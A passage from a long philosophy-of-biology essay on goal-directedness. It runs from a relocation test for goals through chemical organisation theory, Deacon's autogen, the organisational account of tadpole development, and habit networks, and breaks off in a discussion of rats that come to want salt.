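| A human gene | On its own, it lacks the DNA sequence at which copying starts | No |
| A human chromosome | The cell can copy it inside the nucleus, but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| A retrotransposon, a piece of DNA that can insert copies of itself elsewhere | It can spread within the cell, if the cell contains the proteins it needs | Yes, if those proteins are present |
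| A cell | A bacterium does well and many animal cells survive, but a long motor neuron soon dies | Often |
| A piece of tissue or an organ | It usually dies unless a surgeon reconnects it | Rarely |
| A whole organism | It usually survives and can reproduce | Usually |
| A colony of honeybees | Beekeepers move whole hives routinely | Yes |

The result depends on the environment we choose, and Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. They argue that meat grown in a laboratory, which might seem to be a tissue that passes, does not, because it grows only in very particular conditions and would die if someone put it down at a random spot in the same laboratory.

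Passing the test only makes something a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron deliberately don't say what more it needs, because that would involve them in the dispute about whether a bacterium represents anything. They also consider only survival and reproduction as goals, so something that fails the test may still have other goals. Kidneys fail it, yet they are part of Nagel's standard example of a system that corrects every disturbance to the water in the blood. A newborn baby would also do badly if we put it down somewhere at random, but its sucking is still directed at getting milk. The test seems better at identifying things that could have survival as a goal than things that have any goal at all.

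### Whether goal language adds anything

DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms behave as if directed towards goals, and explain this by natural selection. They object to biologists who treat "agency", an organism's capacity to direct itself towards goals, as something that mechanisms and selection can't explain. In their view, biologists need to explain goal-directedness and can't use it to explain anything else.

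DiFrisco and Gawne argue that people infer the goal from the result. If a stem cell turns into a blood cell, someone may say that this was its goal. If it dies instead, nothing in its behaviour rules out saying that it was aiming at death. All animals eventually die, from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so plasticity and persistence alone would make death every animal's goal. The selected-effect theory avoids this problem because organisms didn't evolve their traits by dying. On this point, it agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne.

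Another argument is that goals are no use in the laboratory. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing doesn't help us predict when healing will fail. A biologist who knows the signals that control each stage can block one and see what happens. Similarly, *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. Biologists can already explain this as a chemical system with two stable states, without calling it a decision, and some purely chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns.

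The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target. He agrees that anyone claiming that mechanism and selection cannot explain agency at all would need very good evidence. But people can say that organisms have goals without claiming this. Bourrat and Barron, for instance, accept only what they call weak teleology, in which physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything a goal-directed system does.

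DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks crediting every living thing with a hidden self-awareness. This is a fair warning about the word "agency", but it applies less to "goal" in the broad sense, which can describe a thermostat without implying awareness. DiFrisco and Gawne are probably right, though, that goals add little to an explanation of what *E. coli* does. The cell has one way of climbing, and anyone who knows the tumbling rule can predict its behavior. We learn more from attributing a goal to the rat in the flooded maze, which follows no such simple rule.

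Bourrat and Barron think goal explanations are useful when they save effort without hiding anything we need. A full account of how the heart works would fill a book on fluids, muscle and nerves. But it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood, even though it fails their relocation test and probably has no goals. Biologists also find it useful to treat a gene as if it were trying to make as many copies of itself as possible.

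People may take the shorthand literally or stop looking for the details. Biologists once thought that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her young, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control the queen. In the 1960s, critics attacked explanations of behaviour as being for the good of the group, because these left out how selection was acting on the individuals in it. Okasha's example of *Portia* spiders concerns mechanism rather than evolution. These spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appear to plan the route by scanning the ground first. Experiments suggest that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines they can see. The spider does have the goal of reaching its prey, but anyone who inferred a plan from this would be wrong about how it gets there.

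Bourrat and Barron also value goal explanations as a source of hypotheses to test. For example, if *E. coli* swims towards whatever feeds it, it should ignore chemicals that it can't digest. Adler's results contradict this and give researchers a reason to examine the receptors, which detect a chemical whether or not the cell can use it.

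## A self-maintaining chemical network, and the first goal

Natural selection could make bacteria better at finding sugar only because there were already cells that stayed alive and divided. According to Center Leo Apostel, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, evolutionary theory explains how organisms acquired goals that help them survive, but not the most basic goal, survival itself, which it assumes they already had. From 2020 to 2023, Francis Heylighen, Tomas Veloz and their colleagues tried to explain that goal in a project described in the centre's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*.

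Other researchers have made similar objections. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, point out that selection needs organisms to produce more offspring than can survive, and that producing offspring takes chemical work. They quote Pittendrigh, who wrote that the end of reproducing plays a part in causing natural selection, "but not in causing itself". *Reflections on the origin of life* likewise treats a self-sustaining chemical organisation that can reproduce as a precondition of natural selection.

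The objection may be weaker than it seems, because selection requires things that multiply and differ from one another but doesn't obviously require things that have goals. Many accounts of life's origin begin with molecules such as RNA that copy themselves from materials around them. Such molecules might multiply without doing anything to keep themselves intact, and selection could then favour any that did. The goal of surviving would then be a product of selection, like the goal of finding sugar. It would still help to know what the simplest system directed at its own survival could look like, and the Brussels group has a precise proposal.

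### Sets of substances that keep themselves going

The group builds on chemical organisation theory, which Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio published in 2007. The theory describes a system as a list of resources and a list of reactions that turn some of them into others. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) explains its two main conditions.

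A set of substances is closed if the reactions among them make nothing outside the set. If a and b react to make c, then a and b alone are not a closed set.

A set is self-maintaining if all its reactions can run at rates that replace at least as much of each substance as they use up. Suppose a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. The set of all three is closed, but nothing makes a, so a runs out and leaves b and c. A set can fail to maintain itself even if its reactions make every substance in it. If two molecules of a combine into one of b, and each b turns into one a, every round trip leaves one molecule of a where there were two.

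Let the matrix S record how much of each substance each reaction adds or removes, and let the vector v list how often each reaction happens. The set is self-maintaining if Sv has no negative entries for some v in which every reaction in the set happens.

In this theory, an organisation is a set of substances that is both closed and self-maintaining. The substances present in a steady state always form an organisation. But a set can be an organisation without having a steady state, and a steady state may not survive a disturbance.

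In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen defines a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. An attractor is a state, or a group of states, that a system moves into from many starting points and then stays in. Those starting points form its basin of attraction. "Far from equilibrium" means that the system needs a continuing supply of energy or materials to stay there, which excludes the marble in a bowl. The definition accounts for plasticity and persistence because a disturbed system returns to the attractor unless the disturbance pushes it out of the basin.

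### A network in numbers

Suppose food, f, flows into a dish at 10 units per hour. Substance a turns food into b, and b turns food into a, each without using itself up. If reactions speed up in proportion to the amounts of their ingredients, and we choose convenient units, then a makes b at the rate fa and b makes a at the rate fb. Molecules of a and b also break down after an hour on average. Writing a prime for the change per hour,

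a' = fb − a

b' = fa − b

f' = 10 − fa − fb

With x = a + b for the total, these give

x' = (f − 1)x

f' = 10 − fx

The three substances form an organisation because their reactions produce no other substances and can replace everything that breaks down. The total of a and b, x, stops changing when f = 1, and the food, f, stops changing when fx = 10. The dish therefore settles at f = 1 and x = 10, with 5 units each of a and b.

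Suppose someone removes half of both substances. The remaining 5 units of x at first use only 5 units of food an hour while 10 arrive, so food builds up, peaking at about 1.7 after about twenty minutes. While f is above 1, the network makes molecules faster than it loses them. After an hour x is back to about 8.2, and after four hours it is above 9.9. As x grows, it uses more food, which stops the growth.

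If someone removes only a, the remaining b makes more a. But if someone removes both, x is 0 and stays there, however much food accumulates. A single molecule of either substance could restart the network.

Busseniers and colleagues give an example that shows why using up the food matters. In it, a makes more of itself with the help of a catalyst, c, which the reaction doesn't consume:

a' = (k₁c − k₂)a

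This has the same form as the equation for x, but c never changes, so a either grows for ever or shrinks towards zero unless c equals k₂/k₁ exactly. In the dish, growth lowers f to the level at which growth stops.

The dish contains an autocatalytic set, a group of substances that speed up one another's production. Busseniers and colleagues regard such sets as unpromising candidates for the first goal-directed systems, because they tend to grow until they use up their food unless something outside keeps supplying it. This dish still depends on an outside supply, and if that supply stops, x falls below 1% of its usual level within five hours.

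### Which outcome is the goal

If the food supply falls to 5 units an hour, x settles at 5, while f returns to 1, so the network's goal doesn't seem to be to keep 10 units of a and b. Powers's test, which is based on the disturbances that a system resists, would suggest that the network is controlling the amount of food in the dish, though this seems a strange goal for it to have.

Busseniers and colleagues in the Brussels group allow a goal to be a fixed quantity, but also a pattern of behaviour or a structure that lasts while the quantities change. When the supply falls, a and b still make each other. Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, similarly argues that living things are alive because they can keep up the processes that produce them, not because they have reached a particular state. So the network's goal could be to keep going at any size, just as a person can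 stay alive at many different weights.

This makes the definition of a goal very broad. In Busseniers and colleagues' simplest example, a substance arrives at a constant rate and disappears faster the more of it there is. They say we can see the amount at which it settles as a goal. A bath with the tap running and the plug out behaves similarly, since the water rises until it drains as fast as it arrives. Busseniers and colleagues also adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does, so the bath's purpose would be to keep the water at that level. The flow of water keeps the bath away from equilibrium, so Heylighen's extra condition doesn't exclude it.

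The network's own products keep it going, whereas the water in the bath doesn't make more water. In *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, Heylighen and Busseniers (2022) connect organisations with autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for a network of processes that regenerates itself. If there is a first goal in the dish, this self-production is a more plausible basis for it than the fact that the quantities settle down.

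### What the simulations found

An organisation won't last long outside a computer if any small disturbance can destroy it. The group therefore studied resilience, meaning an organisation's ability to keep going despite disturbances. It wrote software that generates reaction networks and finds the organisations in them. When the networks were large and complex enough, organisations appeared without anyone designing them. The researchers then added or removed resources and reactions and watched whether each organisation survived, collapsed or turned into another one.

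Organisations with larger basins of attraction were more resilient, which is unsurprising because the system can return to them from more states. A more informative result is that a group of organisations can be more resilient than its members. One disturbance may turn an organisation into a second one, and another may turn it back, so the group lasts even though neither member does.

Center Leo Apostel also has a hypothesis about how resilient organisations could arise before natural selection. Disturbances would keep knocking a system out of small basins until it happened to land in a large one, where it would tend to stay. This would sort organisations by how well they last, without any of them reproducing. The group also suspects that all resilient organisations use negative feedback, as the dish does when growth uses up the food.

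The group doesn't yet know how large and complex a network must be before organisations appear, what part catalysts play, when large basins form or how large they must be. It also says it has still to compare its results with real systems, such as the metabolism of cells. *Towards an Analytic Framework for System Resilience Based on Reaction Networks* (Veloz, Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its analysis with a toy model of a farm that produces milk, eggs and grain. A farm is a suitable example because the theory is meant to be general, and *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems* (Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz, 2024) applies it across many disciplines. But the farm model can't show that the first goals on Earth arose in this way.

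### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a different candidate for the simplest system with a goal. His "autogen" resembles a virus that can repair and copy itself without a host. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe how it would work.

1. Two catalysts, A and B, each speed up the production of the other from molecules around them.
2. One of these reactions also makes a by-product whose molecules stick together to form a shell.
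3. Shells grow best where there are plenty of these molecules, which is where the catalysts are busiest. A shell is therefore likely to close around some of the catalysts.
4. The closed shell cuts the catalysts off from their raw materials, so the reactions stop. It also prevents the catalysts from drifting apart.
5. If the shell breaks somewhere with enough raw materials, the reactions start again and make more shell molecules, until a new shell closes. If the contents spread out first, two autogens may form instead of one.

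Each half of this process would end itself if left alone. The catalysts would use up their raw materials or drift apart, and the growing shell would use up the molecules it is made of. When the two are joined, the catalysts supply the shell molecules and the shell protects the catalysts. Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that this makes the autogen's behaviour target-directed. A merely "terminal" process, such as sugar dissolving in tea, runs until outside conditions allow no further change, whereas the autogen stops at a point that its own parts determine and remains able to start again.

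The dish of a and b is like an autogen without a shell, so it dies when its food runs out. An autogen could last until more food arrived, provided its shell had closed in time and trapped at least one molecule of each catalyst. But Deacon and García-Valdecasas are reasoning about how a hypothetical system would probably behave. Their argument makes it plausible that catalysis and shell formation could help each other, but a real mixture might run out of raw materials before shells formed, or form mostly empty ones.

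The two proposals also disagree about what a goal is. For the Brussels group, a system must keep working to stay at its goal. A closed autogen does nothing, so by that standard it isn't maintaining a goal until its shell breaks. Deacon and García-Valdecasas count the closed state as the target because it preserves the ability to begin again. Their view is attractive because a dry seed can do almost nothing for years and still be directed at growing into a plant. The Brussels group could reply that an autogen has a goal only while it is repairing itself.

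García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, gives another reason to prefer the autogen. Like Bedau, he thinks that a process has a goal only if it benefits something, and he can't find anything that an autocatalytic set benefits. If A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A, the cycle produces new molecules, and the old ones gain nothing. He thinks the set can't benefit either, because it is only an abstraction.

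An autogen at least has a boundary, so we can point to the thing that gets repaired. But its molecules can also change, and it can break up and become two autogens. The way it is organised survives these changes, but that is no less abstract than the set of A, B and C. If a pattern of organisation can benefit from lasting, it is hard to see why the pattern in the dish can't. The shell makes autogens easier to count, but it doesn't show that anything is good for them.

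### Why not a convection cell?

When someone heats a pan of oil from below, the hot oil rises, cools at the surface and sinks again. This circular flow, called a convection cell, keeps itself going while the heat is on. The Center Leo Apostel counts it as an organisation, but not as an "effectively" goal-directed one, because even a small fall in the temperature difference may destroy it.

Elsewhere, Center Leo Apostel writes that all organisations are directed at maintaining themselves "from the moment they exist". These claims are consistent only if there are two grades of goal-directedness, and the lower grade includes too much. If all the a and b are removed from the dish, the food that remains is still an organisation. Nothing uses the food up and more keeps arriving, so it meets both conditions without doing anything. The group therefore needs resilience to distinguish systems with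 goals from those without.

Resilience doesn't clearly separate the network from the convection cell, though, because which of them is more resilient depends on the disturbance. If the cook stirs the oil, the currents form again. If he turns off the heat until they vanish and then turns it back on, they return, which a and b could never do. The network copes better with shortages. In the equations, it survives on any steady supply of food, however small, whereas convection needs a minimum temperature difference.

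Deacon and García-Valdecasas suggest a better distinction. The network continues to exist partly because it already exists, whereas the pattern of the currents depends on the oil and the heat, and nothing in the convection cell has to preserve it. Two identical pans of oil on identical stoves will therefore both produce convection, but two dishes with the same food supply can differ permanently if one contains a and b and the other never did.

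This distinction excludes the convection cell, but not a gas flame. A flame lights the gas that arrives next. If a draught shrinks the flame, it grows back, but if someone blows it out, it doesn't relight, although the gas is still flowing. So anyone who says the network has a goal for this reason should say the same of the flame. The group could accept this and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with flames near the bottom and bacteria much higher up. That view is coherent, but it makes the claim that a simple network has a goal a modest one.

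### Whether persistence is a goal

Granite lasts far longer than any organism, but nobody thinks lasting is its goal. Unlike granite, the network replaces its parts and recovers from losses. Still, we only ever find things that have persisted, so finding a self-maintaining network doesn't show that it was aiming to persist. Busseniers and colleagues themselves remark that saying the best survivors survive is a tautology.

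Recovery gives the claim more content, because the network could fail to recover. If someone halves x, the network grows back instead of dwindling to nothing. So the network has a goal in the broad sense, though a very simple one. As with *E. coli*, calling it a goal adds little for anyone who knows the equations.

The proposal answers part of the regress objection. It traces the goal of self-maintenance to molecules that happened to make one another, none of which needed a goal to pass on. It also explains what some processes are for without referring to ancestors. Suppose the dish contained a third substance that stored food when it was plentiful and released it when it was scarce. This would help the network survive a shortage, even if the dish had filled by accident an hour ago and nothing in it had a selected effect.

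A theory of self-maintenance must also explain goals that come and go. Barandiaran and Rama treat an agent's particular goals as temporary attractors, connected as means and ends to the maintenance of the whole. On this view, a dog's drinking could be an attractor that forms when the dog gets thirsty and disappears after it has drunk. But Busseniers and colleagues accept that a system can also have goals that are independent of its survival or work against it. Male antechinuses, for example, mate themselves to death, and we need natural selection to explain why. Self-maintenance may therefore have been the first goal, but it need not be the top goal of everything that came later.

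It is also unclear what has to persist. Center Leo Apostel counts an organisation as surviving even if a disturbance turns it into one with a different structure. Suppose a new substance falls into the dish and reacts with a and b to make c and d, which take all the food and maintain each other while a and b disappear. If this counts as survival, the network can hardly fail to reach its goal as long as something in the dish maintains itself. If it doesn't, the goal was for a and b to keep making each other, and the network has failed.

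## A tadpole that becomes a frog, and goals that change

A living animal can also turn into something with a different structure. A tadpole breathes with gills and swims with its tail, but as it becomes a frog it breaks both down and grows lungs and legs. If the tadpole's goal is to maintain itself, why does it break down organs that work?

The question is particularly awkward for the organisational account of goals, which the philosophers Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno helped to develop. On their view, an organism's activity sustains the conditions that make the activity possible, and its goal is its own existence. Because the account concerns how the organism works now, not what its traits were selected for, even the bacterium that lightning made would have a goal, although it has no ancestors.

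### Parts that maintain one another

The account starts with the distinction between processes and constraints. A process transforms matter or energy, as when a cell breaks down sugar. A constraint channels a process towards a certain outcome without being changed by it. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, gives the examples of a pipe that directs water and an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. The distinction depends on the timescale. Each reaction leaves the enzyme unchanged, but the enzyme eventually breaks down and the cell has to make another.

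Water doesn't build the pipe it flows through. In an organism, though, constraints act on processes that build or repair other constraints. Montévil and Mossio call this closure of constraints in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). Let x → y mean that constraint x acts on a process that produces or maintains constraint y. A set of constraints is closed if, for every constraint x in the set,

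- there is another constraint y in the set such that y → x, and
- there is another constraint z in the set such that x → z.

A heart and lungs meet both conditions. The heart sends the lungs the blood that keeps their cells alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart muscle needs. The dish of a and b meets them too, because each substance speeds up the production of the other without being used up. Taken literally, the definition would also count two tadpoles in separate ponds as one closed set. Defenders of the account therefore add that the constraints must work together. We could express this by requiring a chain of arrows from every constraint to every other.

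Closure is meant to distinguish organisms from other cycles in nature. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water from the lakes forms clouds that bring more rain. The philosopher Georg Toepfer counts this cycle as teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014), because a river's course depends on the slope of the ground, which the water cycle didn't produce. Rivers do dig their own beds, but water would keep circulating even if they didn't.

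Mossio and Bich left open whether whirlpools and convection cells have goals. Bich now excludes them because they have at most one constraint, and an organisation needs parts that do different jobs. This presumably also excludes the gas flame, which was hard to tell apart from the network in the dish.

### Cause and effect of itself

Defenders of the account often trace it to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that a natural purpose is "both cause and effect of itself". His examples were reproduction, growth and the way an organism's parts depend on one another. The parts of an organism produce and shape one another, so each is both an end and a means. The parts of an artefact, by contrast, suit the whole only because its maker had an idea of the whole beforehand.

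Kant didn't believe science could show that any whole in nature determines its parts. As Cuciniello (2026) explains in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, mechanical laws allow parts to produce a whole, but not a whole to determine its parts. Kant concluded that people can only judge organisms as if they had purposes.

His successors try to remove the difficulty by making the whole less mysterious. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, argue that parts in a certain configuration have causal powers because of how they relate to one another. A tadpole's heart depends on the whole tadpole only in the sense that it depends on the network of other organs. This also answers an objection from DiFrisco and Gawne, who say that whenever a whole organism seems to control something, some part of it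 is really in control. The organisational account is compatible with this, since it doesn't treat the whole as a separate thing that acts on the parts.

### A circle of purposes

Mossio and Bich say that an organism's goal and its existence are "one and the same thing". By contrast, cutting bread does nothing to keep a knife in existence. In an animal, the heart beats to circulate blood, the blood keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs supply oxygen that keeps the heart beating, so the chain of purposes returns to its start.

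The lion's hunting and eating also formed a circle, which didn't explain why the lion had those goals. Defenders of the organisational account think their circle is harmless, partly because nothing in it acts backwards in time. Today's heartbeats keep the lungs alive, and the lungs make tomorrow's heartbeats possible. The biologist Robert Rosen argued that, within such a circle, if x makes y then y is what x is for, because y contributes to the existence of x. The effect then explains its cause, although the cause still comes first. Each claimed link in the circle could also turn out to be false, as in Schmidtz's circle of ends.

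The circle gives us a better reason to stop the regress at survival than at the water bowl. If an animal's organs exist only because together they keep the animal alive, then they all serve survival, but they don't all serve standing in the rain. The circle can't explain why there are any animals, though, so we still need to explain how the first self-maintaining systems arose.

Some organs also do nothing to keep their owner alive. A male antechinus would live longer if it didn't mate. Defenders have replied that reproductive organs help maintain an organisation that spans several generations, although this makes it less clear whose existence is the goal.

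### Whether the whole stays the same

The philosopher Thomas Teufel (2011) doubts that anything could be both the cause and the effect of itself. He was objecting to an earlier theory by Peter McLaughlin, but Cuciniello thinks the objection is also a problem for the organisational account. Suppose a tadpole grows some new skin between Monday and Tuesday. For it to cause itself, three things must be true.

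1. The tadpole that causes the new skin exists before the skin does.
2. It is the same tadpole as the one that the new skin helps to make up.
3. Nothing is an effect of its own effects.

Teufel assumes that a whole is the sum of its parts, so a whole with different parts is a different whole. Monday's tadpole and Tuesday's are then different tadpoles, so the second statement is false, and one thing has caused another by ordinary mechanism. If we insist that they are the same tadpole, then the tadpole is an effect of the skin it caused, and the third statement is false. We could instead say that the tadpole is something other than the sum of its parts, but Teufel thinks it would then stay the same "in name only".

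Cuciniello replies that what persists is a set of relations between constraints. The tadpole's cells are replaced, but its gills still supply oxygen to its heart and its heart still pumps blood to its gills. On Monday these relations help determine which new parts the tadpole produces, and on Tuesday the new parts stand in the same relations. The tadpole is still made up of something, namely constraints rather than particular bits of matter. She accepts that the tadpole causes itself in this sense, since no effect comes before its cause.

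This seems reasonable, as a choir can remain the same choir while its singers change. Teufel could answer that relations between organs do nothing on their own, so Monday's organs do all the causing. Cuciniello can accept that, because she wants purposes to be compatible with mechanism. The tadpole's identity matters because we can say that its goal is its *own* existence only if it remains the same thing over time. If Monday's tadpole and Tuesday's were two different things, the first would still explain why the second exists, but we could not describe its goal that way.

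The reply also works only if the relations stay the same, as they do in many cases of repair. If a person loses a kidney, the other one grows and does more work, so the rest of the body still gets what it needs. But a tadpole that replaces its gills with lungs is changing the relations.

### Why the tadpole loses its tail

Cells don't make every protein all the time, and they divide only at certain moments. Bich thinks closure leaves out the important constraints that control this timing, which act on other constraints rather than directly on processes. A kinase, for example, is an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off in response to a signal. Bich calls this regulatory control, and says it can also commit the whole organism to a longer phase such as feeding, rest or growth.

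Bich connects regulation to the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat serves its owner's purpose but has none of its own, because it does nothing to produce or maintain itself. An organism has a purpose because its parts keep it in existence. Bich adds that a regulated organism also *pursues* its purpose, because it can change what it does when its circumstances change.

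Bich and Derek Skillings apply this to development. According to Cuciniello, they see development as regulation that changes the number or kinds of functions in an organism, and they claim that it has no intermediate stages. A tadpole keeps itself alive as a tadpole, just as the frog will keep itself alive as a frog, so it isn't an unfinished frog. At any time, the animal's goal is the organisation it has then. Bich and Skillings think that biologists who define development by the adult wrongly assume that development must be directed towards an end state.

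If a tadpole's goal is to maintain its current organisation, it defeats that goal when it breaks down its gills. Development would then be a long series of successful failures, as Cuciniello puts it. She notes that writers in this tradition sometimes describe the goal as existence in general and sometimes as the particular conditions an organism now depends on. On the first description, the goal is to stay alive in some form, so a tadpole can lose its gills without failing, provided its lungs work in time.

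But this makes it harder to answer Teufel, since hardly any particular relation has to persist. DiFrisco and Mossio have suggested that two stages belong to the same organism if an unbroken causal process links them, even if no structure or function survives. This explains why we count the tadpole and the frog as one animal, but it doesn't give us an organisation that existed at both times and caused itself.

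According to Cuciniello, Tiago Rama (2026) argues that the general goal of staying alive also doesn't explain why the tadpole changes. What a tadpole needs to live as a tadpole doesn't explain why it becomes a frog, or why one stage leads to the next. Rama thinks self-maintenance reaches a fixed goal by varying means, whereas development determines which goals an organism can have. He therefore treats development, maintenance and reproduction as separate goals. The goal of development can be a range of possible forms rather than a detailed plan of the adult.

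Laura Nuño de la Rosa (2010) raised a different problem, about animals too young to maintain themselves. A fertilised egg is an integrated unit with a clear boundary. As Cuciniello describes her argument, a vertebrate embryo loses this integration while the egg divides and the cells rearrange themselves into layers. The individual cells mainly determine what happens in the first divisions. The embryo becomes fully integrated again only after its cells have specialised. If self-maintenance is a result of development, it can't have been the goal of development from the start. Nuño de la Rosa thinks early development is better understood in Aristotle's way, as the realisation of what the embryo has the potential to become.

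Bich and Skillings reply that the egg's early divisions are reproduction, and that development starts only when the resulting cells come together as one organism. This is consistent, but it leaves the early divisions without an explanation in terms of the embryo's goals. Cuciniello suggests treating the whole life cycle as one organised system. The parent's organisation could then support the embryo until it can maintain itself.

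Rama and Nuño de la Rosa have a strong case that development is goal-directed under the broad definition of a goal. Biologists expect development to reach much the same form from different starting conditions, which is plasticity. Bich would say that a tadpole merely converges on being a frog, and that a final state isn't a goal if it plays no causal role. He is right that the future frog causes nothing, but future sugar doesn't draw a bacterium up a gradient either, and the bacterium still has a goal in the broad sense.

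Maintenance and development can overlap as goals, so we don't necessarily need a separate theory for each. Cuciniello points out that a salamander which regrows a limb is repairing itself by a process that looks like development. Some amoebas also gather into a many-celled "slug" to survive. In both cases, organisms preserve themselves by changing their organisation.

### Where regulation gets its goals

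Regulation may explain how a tadpole changes, but we must also explain why its regulation leads to a frog. The circle of heart and gills doesn't explain this, because regulatory constraints work partly independently of the constraints that maintain them. Cuciniello quotes Luca Corti's (2022) question about such a regulatory system: "How can we determine how such a sub-system ought to work?"

If a tadpole's regulation broke down its heart, the tadpole would die, so on the organisational account something would have gone wrong. It is harder to say whether something has gone wrong with a tadpole that never loses its tail but lives a long and healthy life. Cuciniello gives a similar example of a goat that is born with two legs and survives. The goat is defective if evolutionary history sets the standard, but not if the standard is whether its parts can keep it alive.

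Writers in the organisational tradition sometimes say that regulatory systems evolved. Cuciniello thinks this threatens their account, because regulation would then set an organism's goals as a proxy for natural selection, and it would be unclear in what sense those goals were the organism's own.

The answer seems less damaging if we separate how a tadpole works from how it came to work that way. An exact copy of a tadpole, like the bacterium that lightning made, would behave as the original does and lose its tail on schedule. So the tadpole's present organisation is enough to produce the change, even if natural selection explains why real tadpoles have that organisation. But we have to give up the hope that an organism's present organisation could by itself explain where all its goals came from.

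Cuciniello tentatively suggests looking for purpose in the lineage, as another way to keep it within living things. Frogs lay eggs, which become tadpoles, which become frogs. Losing its tail helps keep this longer cycle going, though it does nothing to preserve the tadpole as it is. Some biologists also argue that organisms influence their own evolution. If they do, a lineage might be the cause and effect of itself, and would help shape the goals of its members. Kant had already included reproduction among his examples of self-causation.

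The suggestion explains the loss of the tail better than the tadpole's own survival does. It is less clear that a lineage can have a goal, and Mossio and Bich admit that this is an unusual thing to say. Bich's later theory sets a stricter standard. He now doubts that ecosystems have goals because nobody has shown that they regulate themselves, and it is hard to see what would regulate a lineage of frogs. The long cycle may explain why tadpoles lose their tails even if nothing wants, or is directed towards, the survival of the lineage.

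### Goals in a network

Self-maintenance of the body also explains many things that people do poorly. Barandiaran and Rama extend the organisational account to behaviour by starting with habits. Each time someone acts on a habit, she strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, much as a river deepens the bed that guides it. They think an agent needs a web of habits that depend on one another, not just a single habit, and that this web maintains the agent's way of behaving.

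This could also explain the driver's wish to hear her daughter's concert, since going helps maintain her life as a parent. As with inherited needs, though, the explanation may be too easy, because if she had stayed at work, we could have said that she was maintaining her life as an employee. To avoid this, we would need a way to find out which habits she depends on before we see what she does.

Barandiaran and Rama describe people's goals as a heterarchy, a network whose levels overlap. One of their examples is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. He needs both the drink and the glass, and he can look for each in several places. If the fridge has no ginger ale, he can go to a shop or a café. If every attempt fails, he can give up on ginger ale and satisfy the higher goal another way, such as by drinking iced tea. The drink may also serve several goals at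 once, because he is thirsty, it reminds him of the past, and holding it puts him at ease with other people.

The network still has a top goal, which Barandiaran and Rama identify as maintaining the agent's whole organisation of behaviour. They draw the goals below it as a strict hierarchy, but call this a simplification, since real behaviour usually has to satisfy many partly conflicting goals together. Rama's argument about development, by contrast, would give an organism more than one central goal.

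They also use the network to explain what happens when behaviour fails. An agent that reaches a goal should move on to something else, and one that fails should adjust, try another method or switch to a different goal. A broken washing machine that repeats the same programme for ever does none of these things.

Their main case is a mistake infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often reaches for A again. More rounds at A make the mistake more likely, and infants who stand up to search at B do better than those who sit.

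Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. The infant is looking for the toy, so reaching for A is a mistake by the standard of its own goal, and we can say so without appealing to its evolutionary history. The explanation fits the effect of repeated rounds well, but the delay could also matter because infants forget where the toy is.

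Infants stop making the mistake at around 12 months. Barandiaran and Rama mention a proposal by Clearfield and colleagues that such errors are a necessary step towards more flexible behaviour. If that is right, a reach that fails to get the toy can still help the infant develop, much as losing its tail doesn't help a tadpole swim but is part of becoming a frog.

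## A rat that comes to want salt

An adult animal can start to want something new overnight. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to associate a metal lever with salt. The lever slid out of the wall while a sound played, and then a tube released salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and it disgusted the rats. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids arrived whether or not the rats pressed the levers.

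After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. One night the researchers injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, at first without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had always found the salt disgusting. They approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever almost completely, so the drugs hadn't just made them livelier.

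When the rats tasted the salt solution again later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, as on any earlier day. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though they had enjoyed the strong solution the last time they tasted it.

### What the rats had learned

On many theories of learning, a cue becomes attractive only because good things have followed it. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives a standard rule of this kind. If V is the value of the lever to the rat, R is the value of what follows it, and α is the speed of learning, then after each pairing

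new V = V + α(R − V)

Suppose the salt is worth −10 and α is 0.1. After 50 pairings, V is about −9.95. If the salt then became worth +10, the rat would have to taste it seven times before the lever's value rose above zero. But in the experiment, the lever became attractive before the rats had tasted the salt in their new state.

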